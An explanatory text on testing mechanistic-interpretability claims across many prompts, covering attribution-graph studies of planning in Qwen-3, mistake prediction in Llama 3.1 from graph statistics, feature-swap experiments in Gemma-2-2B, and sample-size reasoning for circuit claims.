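Hanna and Ameisen took the other approach and built graphs for hundreds of separate prompts. They wanted to know whether Qwen-3 models of five sizes plan a word before they reach it, and they set two conditions for calling a feature a plan:

- Forward planning: the feature causes the model to output a particular word later on, at least one token after the next one.
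- Backward planning: the feature also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

The second condition rules out cases that only look like planning. On the prompt "The capital of Texas", a model might already have an active feature for Austin that later leads it to write "Austin". But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so the feature doesn't affect the text leading up to "Austin".

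The main test used descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 required "an". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of these right, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

The researchers used one rule to find planning features on every prompt. A feature counted if it was active on the last token and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activate it most. This rule is much stricter than choosing a supernode's members after looking at each graph, and it doesn't require the same feature to appear for both accountants and architects.

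The researchers then switched these features off where a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly. In sentences that needed "an", switching the features off made the right article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the planning features must act partly through later ones that promote "a" or "an".

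In sentences that needed "a", the same interventions did almost nothing. A model that writes "a" by default needs little planning there. The results therefore support a general claim about sentences that need "an", but not about how Qwen-3 chooses articles in general. Reporting only the average over all 458 sentences could have hidden this difference.

Two similar tasks had mixed results. The mechanism also appeared in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the number of dogs remaining determines whether "is" or "are" comes next. It was more common when the answer was 3 or less, either because the models process small numbers differently or because the transcoders lack features for larger ones. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the interventions failed, mainly because there were too few planning features to change. Those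 that appeared responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender.

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model write a second line for each. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. The researchers analysed up to 100 successful couplets per model and found features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. When they suppressed these features and strengthened those for a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

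To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each line and compared the lines written with and without the intervention. If the model had been planning for the new rhyme, the lines written with the intervention should have suited that rhyme better. But when the features for the new rhyme were switched on, the model completed both kinds of line with that rhyme equally often. So there was little sign that the models wrote the line to fit its ending, as Haiku seems to have done with the word "rabbit".

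Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have no single planning circuit. A pattern recurs in which features for a future word activate others that adjust the words before it, but the particular features and connections differ between tasks. A model may also plan in one task and not in another.

### Predicting mistakes from the shape of a graph

Researchers can also compare graphs by their overall shape, without interpreting individual features. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this to predict mistakes in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and used per-layer transcoders to compute an attribution graph at the end of each step. They reduced each graph to statistics such as the number of active features, the average influence of its nodes and how densely it was connected. They then trained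 a standard classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

The dataset was large, but few of its steps were wrong. Errors made up 0.2% of the 126,624 steps with true/false expressions, 1.2% of the 155,434 arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the 8,737 steps from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, which is the chance, in percent, that it rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

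| Trained on | Tested on true/false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Graph statistics clearly contain information about mistakes. On the kind of problem it was trained on, the classifier beat every method that used only output probabilities or the model's activations. But it would make a poor alarm because mistakes are rare. At a setting that catches 95% of the mistakes in arithmetic, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. Among 10,000 steps with 120 mistakes, it would flag 114 of the mistakes and about 3,700 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

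The signatures mostly don't carry over to other tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than a method that needs no graph, although word problems involve a lot of arithmetic. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, but this doesn't show that the tasks share a signature, because a classifier can learn a separate pattern for each task.

Even perfect transfer wouldn't prove that the mistakes had the same cause. The model makes more mistakes on hard problems, and hard problems might also activate more features. The number of active features would then predict mistakes everywhere, whatever caused them. Failed transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either. The model could use the same addition circuit for a word problem and a bare sum, but the graphs would have different statistics because the text around the numbers is different.

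The timing of the graphs is another reason for caution. A graph computed on the last token of a step explains the next token. The model has already written the wrong number by then, so the graph may reflect its reaction to the mistake. Graphs computed just before the step began were less informative about arithmetic, with an AUROC of 86.0.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a cause in two cases. In one, Llama had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)) and multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the sum in brackets. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the flag to a strongly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they switched the feature off, Llama did the addition first and got the right answer. In the second case, they corrected a mistake by strengthening a feature that wasn't active enough. These cases show that a single feature can affect whether Llama makes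 a mistake. To show that premature multiplication is a common cause of such mistakes, the researchers would have to switch off the same feature in a large sample of these mistakes and, for comparison, in correct steps.

The correctness labels are another weak point. On a sample of about 700 steps, the language model that judged them agreed with people 84.1% of the time, though people agreed with each other only 87.3% of the time. For the true/false and arithmetic steps, the researchers kept only labels that a program confirmed, but the labels for word problems come from the language model alone.

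### Swapping facts with automatically labelled groups

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) again uses prompts about capitals and focuses on what features mean. For each graph of Gemma-2-2B, a language model writes four or five probes, short sentences about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software records where each feature is most active on each probe and uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

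The software labels one feature in the Dallas graph "say capital" because, on the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as" when the next word is "capital". The feature is most active on "is", so without the probes it could easily be mistaken for a detector of that word. The software leaves out any feature whose role or name holds on fewer than 60% of the probes. With five probes, only three have to agree, which isn't much. The probes are also all about the same topic as the original prompt, so the measure shows whether a label is stable around one example, but not whether the feature has the same role for other cities.

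The swaps are the main test of the mechanism across prompts. The researchers fixed the rules after some pilot cases, then applied them to four kinds of question: the capital of the state that contains a city, the author who created a character, the founder of the company behind a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. For each ordered pair of examples, they suppressed the labelled features of the first and amplified those of the second, without freezing attention. A swap counted as a success if the start of the second answer appeared anywhere in the text that followed.

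| Questions | Swaps | Labelled groups, best settings per pair | Labelled groups, one combination for all | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For the main results, in the third column, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, such as state and capital or city alone, and searched for a better strength if a swap failed. The fourth column is closer to a general claim because it uses the same combination for every pair at the default strength, though that combination is still the best of the seven for that kind of question. The researchers also made several attempts with the random features, again matched layer by layer. Even with fixed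 settings, the labelled groups did far better than either control, except for painters.

For prompts about Dallas, the researchers also had a set of groups labelled by a person. With Dallas as the target, swaps worked for 40 of the other 49 states using the automatic groups and for 38 using the human ones. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human groups, none of the swaps worked.

Only swaps of the intermediate step test the two-step explanation, because amplifying features that promote "Austin" should make "Austin" more likely whether or not the model uses an intermediate step. Changing the state alone worked for 24.1% of the pairs, and changing the book alone worked for 63.3%. This is good evidence of an intermediate step for many book characters and for some states. The failures are harder to interpret, because the labelled groups may be incomplete and the default strength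 is often too high.

The 2,450 swaps between states also aren't independent tests, because they come from just 50 prompts and whether a swap worked depended largely on the target state. Nevada, Maine and Vermont, for example, hardly ever worked as targets. The experiment covers all the states but uses only one city from each, so it can't show whether Gemma treats Houston the same way as Dallas.

### How many prompts are enough

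Suppose a researcher draws 20 prompts at random from a family and finds the mechanism in all of them. If a share $p$ of the family lacks the mechanism, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 14% of the family lacks the mechanism. A single failure among the 20 prompts would raise that limit to about 22%. With 260 prompts and no failures, the limit falls to about 1%. When a large sample has no failures, 3 divided by the number of prompts approximates the limit well.

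The calculation works only for random draws. Twenty prompts chosen because they seemed typical or had easy-to-read graphs give no limit, since the choice may have excluded the prompts that would have failed. Leaving unreadable graphs out of a random sample causes the same problem. If the mechanism is clear in 15 graphs and the other five can't be read, the cautious approach is to count the five as failures, which gives a limit of about 46%.

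Related prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. Fifty prompts drawn at random would give a limit of about 6%, and testing all 2,450 ordered pairs among them doesn't lower it to what 2,450 independent prompts would give. For a small family of prompts, researchers can test every member instead of sampling, as they did in the addition study when they measured feature activations on all 10,000 sums.

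### Designing a test for the Dallas circuit

To test whether Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step whenever it names a capital, a researcher would first have to specify which prompts the claim covers. These could be the original sentence with Dallas replaced by any US city of more than 100,000 people. The researcher should also specify whether the prompts include cities for which Haiku gives the wrong capital. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, which is reasonable for finding a circuit, but their result doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

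The researcher could then use some of the cities to develop the test by writing a rule for which features count as "Texas" or "Ohio" and choosing the layers and strength of the intervention. These choices should then stay fixed. The final test needs a random sample of the remaining cities, because a rule adjusted until it works on one set of prompts tends to look better on that set than on others. Feature splitting makes these held-out cities especially important.

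On each new prompt, the researcher would replace the active state features with those of another state, also chosen at random, and check whether Haiku names that state's capital. Repeating the test with a matched set of random features would show how often this happens by chance. Every prompt in the sample should count towards the result, including those on which the rule finds no features.

Finally, the researcher should predict where the mechanism will fail and what the failure will look like. If Haiku uses a memorised shortcut for some famous cities, replacing the state features should affect its answers less for those cities. If it uses the state to find the capital, then when it places a city in the wrong state, it should name that state's capital, and correcting the state features should correct the answer.
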